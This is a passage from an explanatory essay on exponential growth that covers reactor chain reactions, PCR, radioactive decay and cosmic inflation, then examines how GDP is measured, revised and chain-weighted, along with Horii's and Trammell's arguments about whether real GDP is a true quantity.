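In a reactor, operators keep k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, very close to 1. This k is a multiplication factor per generation, not the k in the growth equation. HyperPhysics' *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* gives the example of k = 1.001, where power takes 693 generations to double. If each generation lasted a thousandth of a second, power would double in 0.69 seconds, too fast for mechanical controls.

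A small share of the neutrons makes control possible. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but about 0.65% of those from uranium-235 come later, from the radioactive decay of the fragments. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* sorts the fragments that emit them into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. HyperPhysics takes an average delay of 14 seconds, which gives an average generation time of

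0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 14 s = 0.092 s

With delayed neutrons included, 693 generations take 64 seconds, about 92 times as long as without them. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* uses different figures, with an average delay of 12.5 seconds and a prompt generation time of 0.00005 seconds. These give an average generation time of 0.081 seconds, more than 1,600 times the prompt generation time.

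The simple average is a rough guide only while k exceeds 1 by much less than the delayed share. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, explains that when k exceeds 1 by less than the delayed share, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so they set its pace. Above that threshold, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth by themselves. With k = 1.01 and the same thousandth of a second per generation, they would double the power in about 0.2 seconds.

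The bomb and the reactor run on the same fission reaction, and both have a returns exponent of 1. The bomb's doubling time is 10 nanoseconds and the reactor's is a minute because they differ in the surplus of fissions in each generation and in the generation time. Generation time is the time a feedback process takes to go once around its loop, which in AI development is the time from one improved system to the next. A delay in less than 1% of the neutrons can largely determine the generation time if the chain reaction can't grow without those neutrons.

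### Copying DNA

Laboratories use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to copy a chosen stretch of DNA, for example to detect viruses or to identify people from traces of DNA. In each cycle, heat separates the two strands of each molecule. As the mixture cools, short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the strands, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Under perfect conditions the number of copies doubles every cycle, so 30 cycles turn one molecule into about a billion.

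Real PCR reactions fall a little short of doubling the DNA each cycle. *Simulation of between Repeat Variability in Real Time PCR Reactions* models a reaction that starts with 50,000 copies and multiplies them by 1.90 per cycle. The growth factor stays within 0.01 of that value until the 21st cycle, by which time the DNA has multiplied roughly 450,000-fold, and then growth slows quickly.

Most of this exponential phase passes before laboratories can detect it. They track the reaction with a dye that glows when DNA is present, and *Analysis of qPCR Data* explains that the DNA multiplies exponentially for many cycles before the glow exceeds the background. In the simulated reaction, the glow becomes detectable at about cycle 18, so only about three of the 20 or so exponential cycles are visible. Anyone who began the record at cycle 18 would conclude that the exponential phase was very short.

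Growth then levels off at a plateau, which makes PCR a much better example of an S-curve than the reindeer or the mouse tumours. Biochemists are less sure why it levels off. *Accurate Estimation of Nucleic Acids by Amplification Efficiency Dependent PCR* lists several suspected causes, including exhausted ingredients and damage to the enzyme, and shows that one of them, the rejoining of separated strands, could produce the whole slowdown. As copies accumulate, strands more often meet and rejoin before a primer can attach. This chemical form of crowding is negligible while copies are scarce.

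### Radioactive decay

Radioactive decay is the closest thing in nature to an exact exponential law, although it describes a decline. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that the number of decays per second is proportional to the number of atoms that remain. This gives the exponential equation with a negative rate, dN/dt = −λN, which *Radioactive Decay* traces to quantum mechanics. The law holds because each nucleus has the same chance of decaying in the next second, however old it is and whatever happens to the nuclei around it.

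The best example is a decline, probably because the exponential approximation becomes more accurate as a disturbance shrinks. The approximation depends on the first term of the series dominating the others, which it does less and less as a disturbance grows. A shrinking quantity also can't run out of food or room.

Quantum mechanics predicts that decay can't be exactly exponential forever. At very short times, decay is reversible, and the chance that an atom has decayed grows in proportion to t² instead of t, so the curve of surviving atoms starts out flat. At very long times, the survival probability falls as a power of time, because the energy of any real system has a lowest possible value. This limit adds a small, slowly falling tail to the exponential, which dominates once the exponential part has become even smaller. Winter (1961), in *Evolution of a Quasi-Stationary State*, calculated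 the whole sequence for a particle that escapes through a barrier and found that the exponential phase lies between two periods of oscillation. *The true quantum face of the "exponential" decay law* (2016) offers a proof that decay isn't exactly exponential during any interval.

For ordinary atoms, these deviations are practically impossible to see. *Quantum Late-Time Decay and Channel Dependence* (Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an excited hydrogen atom with an average lifetime of 1.6 nanoseconds. The early deviation lasts about a billionth of that lifetime, and the late one begins after 125 lifetimes. By then only about one atom in 2 × 10^54 would still be excited, so even a sample of excited hydrogen the size of the Earth would probably have none left.

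Wilkinson, Bharucha and colleagues (1997) first observed the early deviation from exponential decay, in *Experimental evidence for non-exponential decay in quantum tunnelling*. They trapped sodium atoms in a wave of laser light and accelerated the wave, so that atoms gradually escaped by quantum tunnelling, which lets a particle pass a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Physics Today reported that almost no atoms escaped at first, that the escape rate then rose above its final value, and that ordinary exponential decay began after 10 to 15 microseconds.

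The same group later used the effect to change the speed of decay. In Fischer, Gutiérrez-Medina and Raizen's *Observation of the Quantum Zeno and Anti-Zeno effects in an unstable system*, they interrupted the escape to measure how many atoms remained, and each measurement restarted the non-exponential phase. Measuring after every microsecond of tunnelling slowed the decay because it kept returning the atoms to the flat part of the curve, while measuring after every five microseconds sped it up because each interval included the steep part. If the decay had been exponential from the start, the measurements would not have changed its rate.

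The evidence for the late deviation is less secure. In 2006 Rothe, Hintschich and Monkman reported it in the light that dissolved organic molecules emit after a laser pulse. *Analysis of the Breakdown of Exponential Decays of Resonances* (2018) explains that large molecules in a solvent have a broad spread of energies, which makes the non-exponential tail strong enough to detect within about 20 lifetimes. Giacosa and colleagues tested five dyes and found a tail in two of them after about ten lifetimes. The tail fell at different rates in two colour bands. In one of the dyes, the rates were roughly t^−1.5 and t^−2.

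Complicated molecules could produce such power-law tails without any quantum deviation from exponential decay. Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues compared their data with several rival explanations in *Late-Time Power Laws in Fluorescence Decays* (2026). Two couldn't reproduce the sharp change from exponential to power law. Another, in which pairs of excited molecules collide and emit light late, could, but it predicted the same tail in both colour bands. More elaborate versions remain possible, and the quantum explanation requires an unusual distribution of energies whose physical cause is unknown.

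Nobody has directly measured a late deviation from exponential decay in a radioactive nucleus. *Nonexponential tunneling decay of a single ultracold atom* (2017) mentions a search in manganese-56 that covered dozens of lifetimes and found no deviation. *Hidden evidence of non-exponential nuclear decay* (2004) claims evidence of one in beryllium-8, but only inferred from other measurements. Radioactive decay thus supports the "never exact" reading of the claim about nature in principle, but it also shows that this reading can matter very little in practice.

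### Brief growth over a large range

Cosmic inflation may be the largest case of exponential growth. Many cosmologists think that the universe expanded almost exponentially for a tiny fraction of a second at its beginning, because the energy driving the expansion hardly thinned out as space grew. In typical models, distances grew by a factor of at least 10^26, or about 86 doublings. Nobody has observed inflation directly. Cosmologists infer it from the nearly uniform radiation left over from the early universe and from the pattern of slight variations in that radiation, but other explanations have supporters.

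The table compares inflation with cases of growth that people have observed or modelled.

| What grew | Doublings | Total growth | Time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in one of Lenski's flasks | 6.6 | 100-fold | less than a day | nutrients ran out |
| Reindeer on St Matthew Island | 7.7 | 200-fold | 19 years | a hard winter, perhaps with a food shortage |
| DNA in the simulated PCR | 19 | 450,000-fold | 20 cycles | crowding or exhausted ingredients |
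| Fissions in a kilogram of uranium-235 | about 80 | 10^24-fold | under a microsecond | the core expanded |
| Distances during inflation (inferred) | at least 86 | at least 10^26-fold | a tiny fraction of a second | the driving energy turned into matter and radiation, in most models |

All of these processes were bounded and most were brief, yet they grew by factors ranging from a hundred to more than 10^24. To estimate how far a bomb's chain reaction would go, Serber had to work from the speed of the neutrons, the size of the core and the rate at which hot uranium expands.

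## What GDP measures and how its rules have changed

One can count fissions and copies of DNA, but GDP adds together haircuts, steel, surgery and software, which share no unit except money. Statisticians therefore need rules for what to include and how much weight to give each product. The complaint that GDP is "shifting" means that these rules change, while the complaint that it is "ill-defined" means that no single figure would be correct even if the rules stayed the same and the data were perfect.

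### What goes into the total

GDP includes only final goods and services, which avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. GDP rises by $4, the price of the bread, not by the $7 that changed hands. The amounts that the three add to the value of what they bought ($1, $1 and $2) also total $4, as do the wages and profits they earn.

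Measured by spending, GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government spending on goods and services, and exports minus imports. It also includes some things that are not sold. Statisticians add the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, and they value state schools and police forces at what they cost to run. They leave out unpaid housework, leisure, damage from pollution, and sales of second-hand goods, which they already counted in an earlier year. They also don't subtract the wear on machines and buildings, which is why the product is called "gross".

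Statisticians also have to choose which production counts as a country's own. Until 1991 the headline figure in the United States was gross national product, which counts what Americans' labour and property produce anywhere in the world. That year the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, switched to GDP, which counts what labour and property located in the country produce, whoever supplies them.

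Nominal GDP values everything at the prices of the day, so it rises with inflation. Real GDP removes the price changes, but prices don't all rise at the same rate, so statisticians have to choose which year's prices to use.

### Two goods and several growth rates

Charles Steindel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explained the problem using an imaginary economy that makes only potato chips and computers (*Chain-weighting*, 1995). Production of chips rises slowly, and so does their price. Every five years, the number of computers doubles and their price halves.

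| | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags of chips | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| Price per bag | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Computers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Price per computer | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |

At 1977 prices, output rises 253%, from $30,000 in 1977 to $106,000 in 1992. At 1992 prices, the same quantities of chips and computers rise in value by only 53%, from $36,250 to $55,500. A computer is worth 5,000 bags of chips at 1977 prices but only about 357 at 1992 prices, so the growth in computer production adds far more to the first figure.

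Chain-weighting is a compromise that uses each period's own prices. Steindel's simplified version calculates growth over each five-year period twice, using the starting prices and then the ending prices, and averages the two. Compounding the three averages gives growth of 108% over the full 15 years.

| Period | Growth at 1977 prices | Growth at 1992 prices | Chain-weighted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
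| 1977–82 | 40% | 13% | 33% |
| 1982–87 | 52% | 15% | 27% |
| 1987–92 | 66% | 18% | 23% |
| 1977–92 | 253% | 53% | 108% |
| Average per year | 8.8% | 2.9% | 5.0% |

Whether real GDP looks exponential also depends partly on how statisticians weight the products. With fixed prices from either year, growth speeds up, because the number of computers doubles every period and they make up a growing share of the total. With chain-weighting, growth slows down. Computers get cheaper as fast as they multiply, so spending on them stays at $10,000 while spending on chips rises, and their weight in the total falls.

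Until the mid-1990s, BEA calculated real GDP using the prices of a fixed base year, which it moved forward from time to time. From 1985 to 1995, computer prices fell by an average of 11% a year, while real spending on computers rose by 21% a year. Because of the falling prices, each new base year gave computers a smaller weight, which lowered measured growth for earlier years. Moving the base from 1982 to 1987 cut measured growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year.

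BEA made chain-weighted growth its main measure in 1996. It calculates growth between neighbouring years twice, once at each year's prices, and averages the two growth factors by taking the square root of their product. Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, traces this average to Irving Fisher's work of 1922. Changing the base year no longer changes past growth rates, but the parts of real GDP no longer add up exactly to the total, so nobody can state manufacturing's precise share of real GDP.

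Chaining year by year also makes the choice of prices matter less, because prices change little in one year. If the changes in Steindel's example were spread evenly over time, growth in the first year would be 6.2% at 1977 prices and 5.7% at 1978 prices. The gap for the first five years as a whole was much larger, between 40% and 25%.

Still, the example shows what "ill-defined" can mean. We know every price and quantity in Steindel's economy exactly, but we have to choose a method before we can say how much it grew. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell distinguishes this problem from gaps in the data, which better surveys could in principle fill. The method problem would disappear only if everyone divided their spending in the same proportions no matter how rich they were. Because people don't, chain-weighted GDP can depend on the order in which products appear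 and grow, as well as on where the economy ends up.

### From the first rulebook to the 2025 edition

The charge that GDP is shifting is easier to document. Countries compile GDP using a common set of recommendations, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United Nations' *Historic Versions of the System of National Accounts* traces these to a 1947 report by a committee under the British economist Richard Stone. The first edition, published in 1953, was short, with six standard accounts and twelve tables. The 1968 edition added balance sheets and tables of what industries buy from one another, and gave more attention to measuring output at constant prices.

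Later editions widened what counts as investment. The 1993 edition added mineral exploration, computer software and artistic originals such as films (van de Ven 2022). The 2008 edition added research and development, as well as weapons systems.

A change of this kind raises GDP without anyone producing more. For example, a company might sell $100 million of medicines and pay its scientists $10 million to look for new ones. The old rules treated the scientists' pay as a cost of making medicines, so the company contributed $100 million to GDP, if we ignore what it bought from others. Under the 2008 rules, the research is a separate product that the company makes for itself, and statisticians value it at its cost, which raises the contribution to $110 million.

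The 2025 edition does the same for data. Mitchell, Heys and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Data as an Asset in the System of National Accounts*, argued that the accounts could hardly stay relevant if they left out something that businesses in every industry now use. The 2008 edition counted databases as assets but not the information in them. Singh (2025) gives the new definition of data, which covers information that someone produces by observing things and recording, organizing and storing the results digitally. The information must also bring an economic benefit in production.

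Most companies collect data for their own use, so there is usually no market price, and statisticians will value data at what they cost to produce. A dataset that cost a million dollars to produce will therefore add a million dollars to investment, whether it turns out to be useless or makes its owner rich. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a 2024 draft on digital products, recommends treating data that last less than a year as an ordinary running cost where possible, but acknowledges that companies often can't separate them from longer-lasting data. Under the draft, people who let a website collect their data are not providing a service to it. Artificial intelligence systems count as a kind of software, which countries should preferably report separately.

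The draft leaves the value that people get from free online platforms out of GDP and puts it in a separate, extended account. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) recommends the same for unpaid household work. It also recommends counting a return on the buildings and equipment that public services use, which raises the measured output of governments. The report describes net domestic product, which subtracts wear on capital and depletion of natural resources, as the better measure of growth in principle, and recommends using it alongside GDP.

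The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommends the new edition as the international standard, but the rules are not binding. Countries adopt them at their own pace, so neighbouring countries may follow different editions for some years. The edition itself, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps its predecessor's theoretical framework, which helps explain why Coyle found the changes disappointingly small.

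### How much the revisions matter

The United States began to count research as investment in 2013. The change raised nominal GDP for 2012 by about $400 billion, or 2.5%. Other changes made at the same time, including counting films, books and music as investment, brought the total increase to 3.6%.

BEA recalculated the figures back to 1929 under the new rules, so growth changed much less than the level of GDP. Average real growth from 1929 to 2012 went from 3.2% to 3.3% a year. Adding the same percentage to every year's GDP would have left growth unchanged, so only an increase in research's share of GDP could raise it. If that share had risen from zero to 2.5% over 80 years, it would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year. BEA also reported that the revisions to annual growth that accompanied the change to chain-weighting were small from 1959 onwards.

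Nigeria's revision in 2014 was far larger. Its statisticians had been weighting industries by the economy's structure in 1990, when mobile telephones and the country's film industry hardly existed. When they moved the base year to 2010 and improved their coverage, GDP for 2013 rose from 42 trillion naira to 80 trillion, or from about $270 billion to $510 billion. Nigeria overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy without producing anything extra. The new estimates initially went back only to 2010, so joining them directly to the older figures would have shown a huge boom that never happened. The usual remedy is to extend the new level backwards using the old growth rates, but this assumes that the missing industries grew as fast as those already counted, and telephones surely grew faster.

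Growth rates can also be misleading. In 2016 Ireland's statistical office announced that real GDP had grown by 26% in 2015. Multinational companies had moved valuable assets, mostly intellectual property, to their Irish subsidiaries. Production that those subsidiaries commissioned in other countries then counted as Irish output, and the profits from it as Irish income. The figure followed the international rules but was a poor measure of living standards in Ireland. The statistical office has since published a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion. For 2016, this measure was about 30% lower than GDP.

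These cases show that single-year figures for small countries and comparisons of unrevised GDP levels are unreliable. They matter much less for the claim that American GDP has grown almost exponentially, because that claim rests on many decades of growth in a large economy whose statisticians revise past figures along with current ones. Relocated profits also largely cancel out in world GDP, because they are added to one country's GDP and subtracted from another's.

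### Better products and free ones

GDP can also miss things that people value, and this problem would remain even if the rules never changed. The IMF's *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (2025) claims that assessments of the world's economies may be off by trillions of dollars because official measures haven't kept up with technology. World GDP exceeds $110 trillion, so each trillion is slightly less than 1% of it.

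A computer that costs the same as last year's model but works twice as fast is effectively cheaper. Statistical agencies try to account for this with hedonic price indexes, which BEA describes as tools for working out standardized prices for products whose quality changes quickly. Statisticians estimate how a computer's price depends on features such as speed and memory, so they can compare a new model's price with what a machine with the same features would have cost the year before. If they miss some of the improvement, they overstate inflation and understate real growth.

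In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light itself rather than the price of candles, lamp oil or electricity. A thousand lumen-hours, slightly more light than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. A conventional index, which follows the prices of fuels and lamps, would have shown the price rising three- to fivefold. Nordhaus calculated that such an index overstates the price of light in 1992 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, an error of about 3.6% a year.

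Light is an extreme case, and haircuts have improved much less. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with 0.6 points coming from new products and better quality. Over a century, an error of 0.6 points a year would make the true increase in consumption about 80% larger than the measured one. Statistical agencies have improved their methods since 1996.

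Free products pose a different problem, because GDP weights products by what people spend on them. Wikipedia is free, so its articles add nothing directly to consumption, and it may have lowered measured output to the extent that it replaced printed encyclopedias. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods. They estimate these benefits by offering people money to give up a product for a time, and they make the offers real for some participants to encourage honest answers. In an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, the typical American Facebook user wanted $48 to give up the site for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

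In a draft of the later study, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) calculated that counting Facebook would add between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of welfare. Improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 points, a large amount for an economy that normally grows by 2% or 3% a year. But such figures are hard to add up across products. In the earlier work, the median person valued search engines at about $17,500 a year when answering hypothetical questions. If we added similar amounts for email, maps, electricity and running water, the total could easily exceed everything people earn, because people value each product on the assumption that they keep all the others.

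### Housework and public services

A meal cooked in a restaurant adds its full value to GDP, but a meal cooked at home adds only the cost of the ingredients. When people move from unpaid housework into paid jobs and buy meals and childcare, GDP grows faster than the total amount of work they do. BEA researchers have estimated that including household production would have raised American GDP by nearly 40% in 1965 but only about 25% in 2010, because people spent less time on housework and earned more elsewhere. Including it therefore lowers average growth over those 45 years by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Leaving out housework makes GDP overstate growth in this period, although GDP usually understates growth from quality improvements and free products.

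The output of public services such as schools is hard to measure because it has no price. If statisticians measure a school's output by its costs, a teacher who finds a way to teach twice as well adds nothing to real GDP, and the measured productivity of schools can't rise. Some countries, including Britain, therefore count lessons or operations instead. When schools closed and hospitals postponed operations in 2020, Britain's measured real GDP fell by more than it would have if statisticians had counted only the costs. However, when statisticians count lessons, a crowded lesson counts as much as a good one.

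### Whether the errors change the trend

A constant error in the measured growth rate affects how fast GDP appears to grow, but not whether the growth is exponential. If true growth is always 0.6 percentage points above a steady measured rate, both lines are straight on a logarithmic scale and the true one is steeper. The error would have to get larger or smaller over time to turn an exponential trend into something else.

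Productivity growth in the United States fell from about 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to about 1.3% in the following decade. One explanation was that GDP was missing more and more as the digital economy grew. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They found that official figures understated improvements in computers and related equipment, but that correcting the error made the measured slowdown slightly larger. The correction raised growth more before the slowdown than after it, because the United States made more of this equipment itself in the earlier period. They also found that free digital services, though valuable, mostly improve people's leisure and are too small to make up for the lost growth.

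Chad Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 2017 using a different method. Without the slowdown, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, roughly a sixth of GDP, and existing estimates of the internet's benefits were far smaller than that. The slowdown had also occurred in dozens of other countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more digital technology. Neither study covers the latest AI systems, but both make it unlikely that measurement errors were hiding rapid growth before those systems appeared.

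GDP also remains informative about how people live. Trammell, who criticizes GDP, grants that someone who had to move to a randomly chosen country would almost always be better off in one with a higher GDP per person. In 2016 the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. It was closely correlated with GDP per person, though the two measures differed considerably for some countries. France's income per person was about 67% of the American level, but its welfare was about 92%, because the French lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes.

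### GDP before there were national accounts

Official annual estimates for the United States begin in 1929, as Sutch notes in his introduction to the accounts, so nearly the first hundred years of Horii's series are reconstructions. Historians build them mainly from censuses, which recorded farm and factory output every ten years, and fill the gaps with surviving annual series. This method shows long-run growth much more reliably than individual booms and slumps. A 20% error in the 1830 level would change average growth since then by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

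Records from earlier centuries are thinner, and England has some of the best. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), by Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and colleagues, estimates farm output from the accounts of medieval manors, which record what was sown and harvested, and industrial output from sources such as tin production and customs records. It finds that income per person roughly doubled between 1270 and 1700. Gregory Clark, using wages, rents and other incomes, found little or no lasting growth between the fifteenth century and about 1800.

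Part of the disagreement comes from converting daily wages into yearly income. Medieval accounts usually record a labourer's pay per day but not the number of days worked. A labourer who worked 250 days earned two-thirds more than one who worked 150 at the same daily rate. If the working year lengthened over the centuries, income could have risen even while daily wages stayed the same.

Where output records are missing, as for much of early modern Spain and Italy, historians often estimate output from the demand side. They infer food consumption from wages, food prices and what is known about how poorer populations spend their money, and they use the share of people living in towns to estimate the rest of the economy. These estimates can show large differences between periods, but they depend heavily on the assumption that towns and industry grew together.

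There is hardly any direct evidence of total output in the ancient world. The best-known estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. His *The World Economy* (2001) puts income per person in every major region between $400 and $450 a year, both at the start of the first century and in the year 1000, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. He took $400 as roughly the minimum for survival. His estimates stay nearly flat over those thousand years largely because he assumed that people lived near subsistence, not because he found that growth was absent. Clark, reviewing Maddison's work, dismissed all his figures for the years before 1820 as fictions.

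With income per person almost fixed, the growth of ancient world GDP depends almost entirely on population, which is also uncertain. Published estimates for the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million people. If the population in 1500 was 450 million, near the middle of the usual range, then it grew by an average of 0.065% a year from the lower estimate but only 0.008% from the higher one, an eightfold difference.

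## How GDP can grow exponentially when no product does

Statisticians don't measure the level of real GDP every year and then work out how fast it has grown. They first calculate a growth rate for each year. Then they choose a reference year, give it a convenient level, and multiply the yearly rates together:

real GDP in year T = real GDP in the reference year × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + g_T)

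A series built this way grows exponentially whenever the yearly growth rates are positive and steady. Horii points out that an exponential GDP series shows only that these rates were positive and steady. Because the mix of products changes over time, exponential GDP growth doesn't imply that the quantity or quality of any product, or the number of products, has grown exponentially.

### One new product at a time

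Imagine an economy that produces the same quantities of everything year after year, so its growth is zero. Then somebody invents the electric bicycle. For ten years, people spend 10% of their money on electric bicycles, and each year the number sold rises by 50% while the price falls by a third. GDP growth is the average growth of all products, weighted by spending, so it is 10% of 50%, or 5% a year. After ten years, the number sold each year has risen 58-fold and everyone who wants an electric bicycle has one. Sales level off, and the price keeps falling until electric bicycles take up hardly any spending. By then somebody has invented another product, and the same thing happens again.

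After a hundred years and ten such products, measured GDP is 132 times its starting level. Someone who could originally choose from 100 kinds of goods can now choose from 110, and the quantities of the first 100 haven't changed.

Each new product takes the same share of spending, so it raises GDP by the same percentage however high measured GDP already is. The number of products grows linearly, by one per decade, but GDP grows exponentially because its yearly growth rates are multiplied together. The figure of 132 comes from weighting each year's growth by spending at the start of the year. The American method, which averages growth at both years' prices, also gives exponential growth, at 4.2% a year, for a 62-fold increase.

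The example assumes that people will spend a tenth of their income on the first few bicycles, when each one costs 58 times as much as it will ten years later, and will do the same for every later invention. Few products take up that much of people's spending, but ten products with 1% each would have the same effect. Trammell cites some historical support for this pattern from the economist James Bessen, who found that important categories of goods took up a growing share of spending as they became more abundant, and a shrinking share once people had nearly enough of them. But nobody seems to have measured how much of actual GDP growth happens this way.

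### Horii's theory

Horii's simplest illustration uses medicines. In every period, one new medicine enters the market at a price of 2. Its price falls to 1 in the next period and to zero after that. People use more of it as it gets cheaper.

| Medicine | Price now | Quantity last period | Quantity now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 2 | none | 1 |
| One period old | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two periods old | 0 | 2 | 3 |
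| Older | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At current prices, this period's output is worth 4 and last period's is worth 1, so GDP has grown by 300%. It grows by 300% in every later period too, although people never use more than three units of any medicine.

In a second example, each medicine eradicates its disease within two periods. Companies make one unit of each medicine at a price of 2, one more the next period at a price of 1, and then stop. Total production is always two units per period. At current prices, this period's two units are worth 3 and last period's are worth 2, so measured GDP grows by 50% per period and is 58 times as high after ten periods. GDP grows at this rate whether or not people become better off, which depends on where the diseases come from. If each medicine removes an old disease, people get steadily healthier, but if a new disease appears every period, they only stay as healthy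 as they were.

Horii shows that measured growth settles at a positive constant rate under three conditions:

1. New goods keep arriving. A constant number per year is enough.
2. The price of each good, adjusted for quality, falls relative to the prices of newer goods.
3. Very old goods take up only a limited share of spending, because they have become very cheap or because people no longer want them.

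The growth rate is then the average speed at which goods are getting cheaper relative to new ones, weighted by spending. Each good improves more slowly as it ages, but newer goods keep replacing older ones, so the average stays the same. Similarly, the average rate at which a school's pupils get taller can stay steady for a century, even though every child eventually stops growing.

Horii's main model has a fixed number of researchers who invent a constant number of goods per year. Companies then get better at making each good:

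dq/dt = β × q^ψ

Here q is productivity in making the good, β is its initial rate of improvement, and ψ is a returns exponent between 0 and 1, so the productivity of every good grows sub-exponentially. Long-run GDP growth is

g = β × (ψ − ε) / (1 − ε)

where ε is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. It has to be below 1 in this version, so that people spend less on a good as it gets cheaper. In one numerical example, Horii sets β to 4% a year, ψ to 0.9 and ε to 0.8, which makes GDP grow by 2% a year. A new good improves by 4% a year at first, by 2.9% a year after a century and by 0.8% a year after a thousand years.

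The theory is a partial answer to the knife-edge objection. Conventional models with a constant number of researchers produce a constant growth rate only if the returns exponent is exactly 1, an assumption that the economist Charles Jones called "completely arbitrary" in 1995. In Horii's model, any value of ψ above ε is enough. With the other numbers unchanged, growth would be a constant 1% a year if ψ were 0.85 and a constant 3% if it were 0.95. At 0.8 or below, long-run growth would be zero.

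The long-run growth rate in this model doesn't depend on how many goods people invent each year. When Horii simulates a permanent 10% increase in research productivity, GDP growth rises for a while and then returns to its old rate. People invent more goods each year, but eventually statisticians have proportionally more existing goods to compare them with. GDP growth could therefore be steady even if the pace of invention had permanently changed.

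This makes GDP a weaker counterexample to the claim that exponential growth never lasts. Measured GDP may have grown almost exponentially for two centuries even though no underlying process had a returns exponent of 1. But Horii has shown only that this could happen, not that it did. Horii assumes that prices and quantities follow the same life cycle for every generation of goods, and that a new good always costs the same number of hours of work when it first appears. Horii also notes that electronics go through their life cycle quickly while basic goods such as grain hardly have one, and extends the model to an economy with several such sectors. Data would be needed to tell whether the life cycles of goods have stayed the same since 1830.

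### Growth from a passing fashion

A chained series can rise even if no one invents anything and production ends where it began. Suppose people spend 1% of their money on hats, and the quantities of everything else never change. Hats come into fashion, and their price rises until they take up 10% of spending. Hatmakers double production, and the price halves. Then the fashion passes, the price falls until hats take up 1% of spending again, and hatmakers halve production. Every price and quantity is now back at its original level.

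If statisticians weight growth by spending at the start of each step, doubling hat output when hats are 10% of spending adds 10% to GDP. Halving it when hats are 1% of spending subtracts only 0.5%, so GDP ends up 9.5% higher than it started. The American method reduces this false gain to 6.8%. Ten such fashions would nearly double GDP measured this way, though a direct comparison of the first year with the last would show no growth.

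Statisticians call this chain drift. It can also lower measured GDP, as it would if hatmakers expanded before the fashion arrived and cut back at its height. The problem is worst when prices bounce up and down within a year, as they do with supermarket special offers, which is one reason to chain yearly figures rather than monthly ones. Chain drift can't explain most of American growth since 1830, because Americans have more of most things than they had then. But the level of a chained series does depend on how prices and quantities changed along the way, as well as on where they ended up.

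### When consumption is a single quantity

Trammell argues that the same problem arises even if fashions never change what people want, unless everyone has the same homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic if people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. If these shared preferences also never change, real consumption behaves like a true quantity, in that more of it is always better and the order in which goods grow makes no difference.

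To see why, let U be a measure of satisfaction that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles. Homothetic preferences always allow such a measure. Let xᵢ be the quantity of good i, and Uᵢ the satisfaction that one more unit of it would bring. People who spend their money sensibly buy goods until prices are proportional to Uᵢ, so the share of spending on good i is xᵢUᵢ/U. Weighting the growth of each good by its share then gives

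sum of (xᵢUᵢ/U) × (dxᵢ/xᵢ) = (sum of Uᵢdxᵢ)/U = dU/U

Real consumption therefore grows exactly as much as U, which depends only on what people have now. If one good adds 1% to consumption this year and another adds 2% next year, the total growth is about 3%, and it would be the same in either order.

Real preferences aren't homothetic, because the share of their money that people spend on each good depends on how rich they are. As Trammell observes, Elon Musk spends a smaller share on basic calories than a starving person does. The growth of one good can therefore change the weight of another, so the order in which goods grow starts to matter.

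In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined a Mongol empire whose people could consume only horses. If ten horses count as twice as much consumption as five, consumption goes to infinity as the herd grows. But he thinks even an unlimited number of horses would be worth less to a person than the finite amount a middle-class American has today. He concludes that "real GDP is not a quantity".

Economists who study price indexes have known about this dependence on the route since at least the 1970s. Trammell also cites a 2010 paper by Bellaïche that found weaker conditions that prevent it, but those conditions restrict technology as well as preferences. If an economy's technology could develop in any direction, only homothetic preferences shared by everyone prevent the dependence.

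### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example begins with an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it every year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once performances are fairly common, their number grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good. As food becomes plentiful, an extra meal is worth less and less, so people spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

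People in this economy have as much food as they would have had if nobody had invented the quartet, and they also have music. Yet real GDP eventually falls below what it would have been without the invention, and the gap keeps widening. Over a century, 5% annual growth multiplies GDP by 132, while 1% annual growth multiplies it by 2.7.

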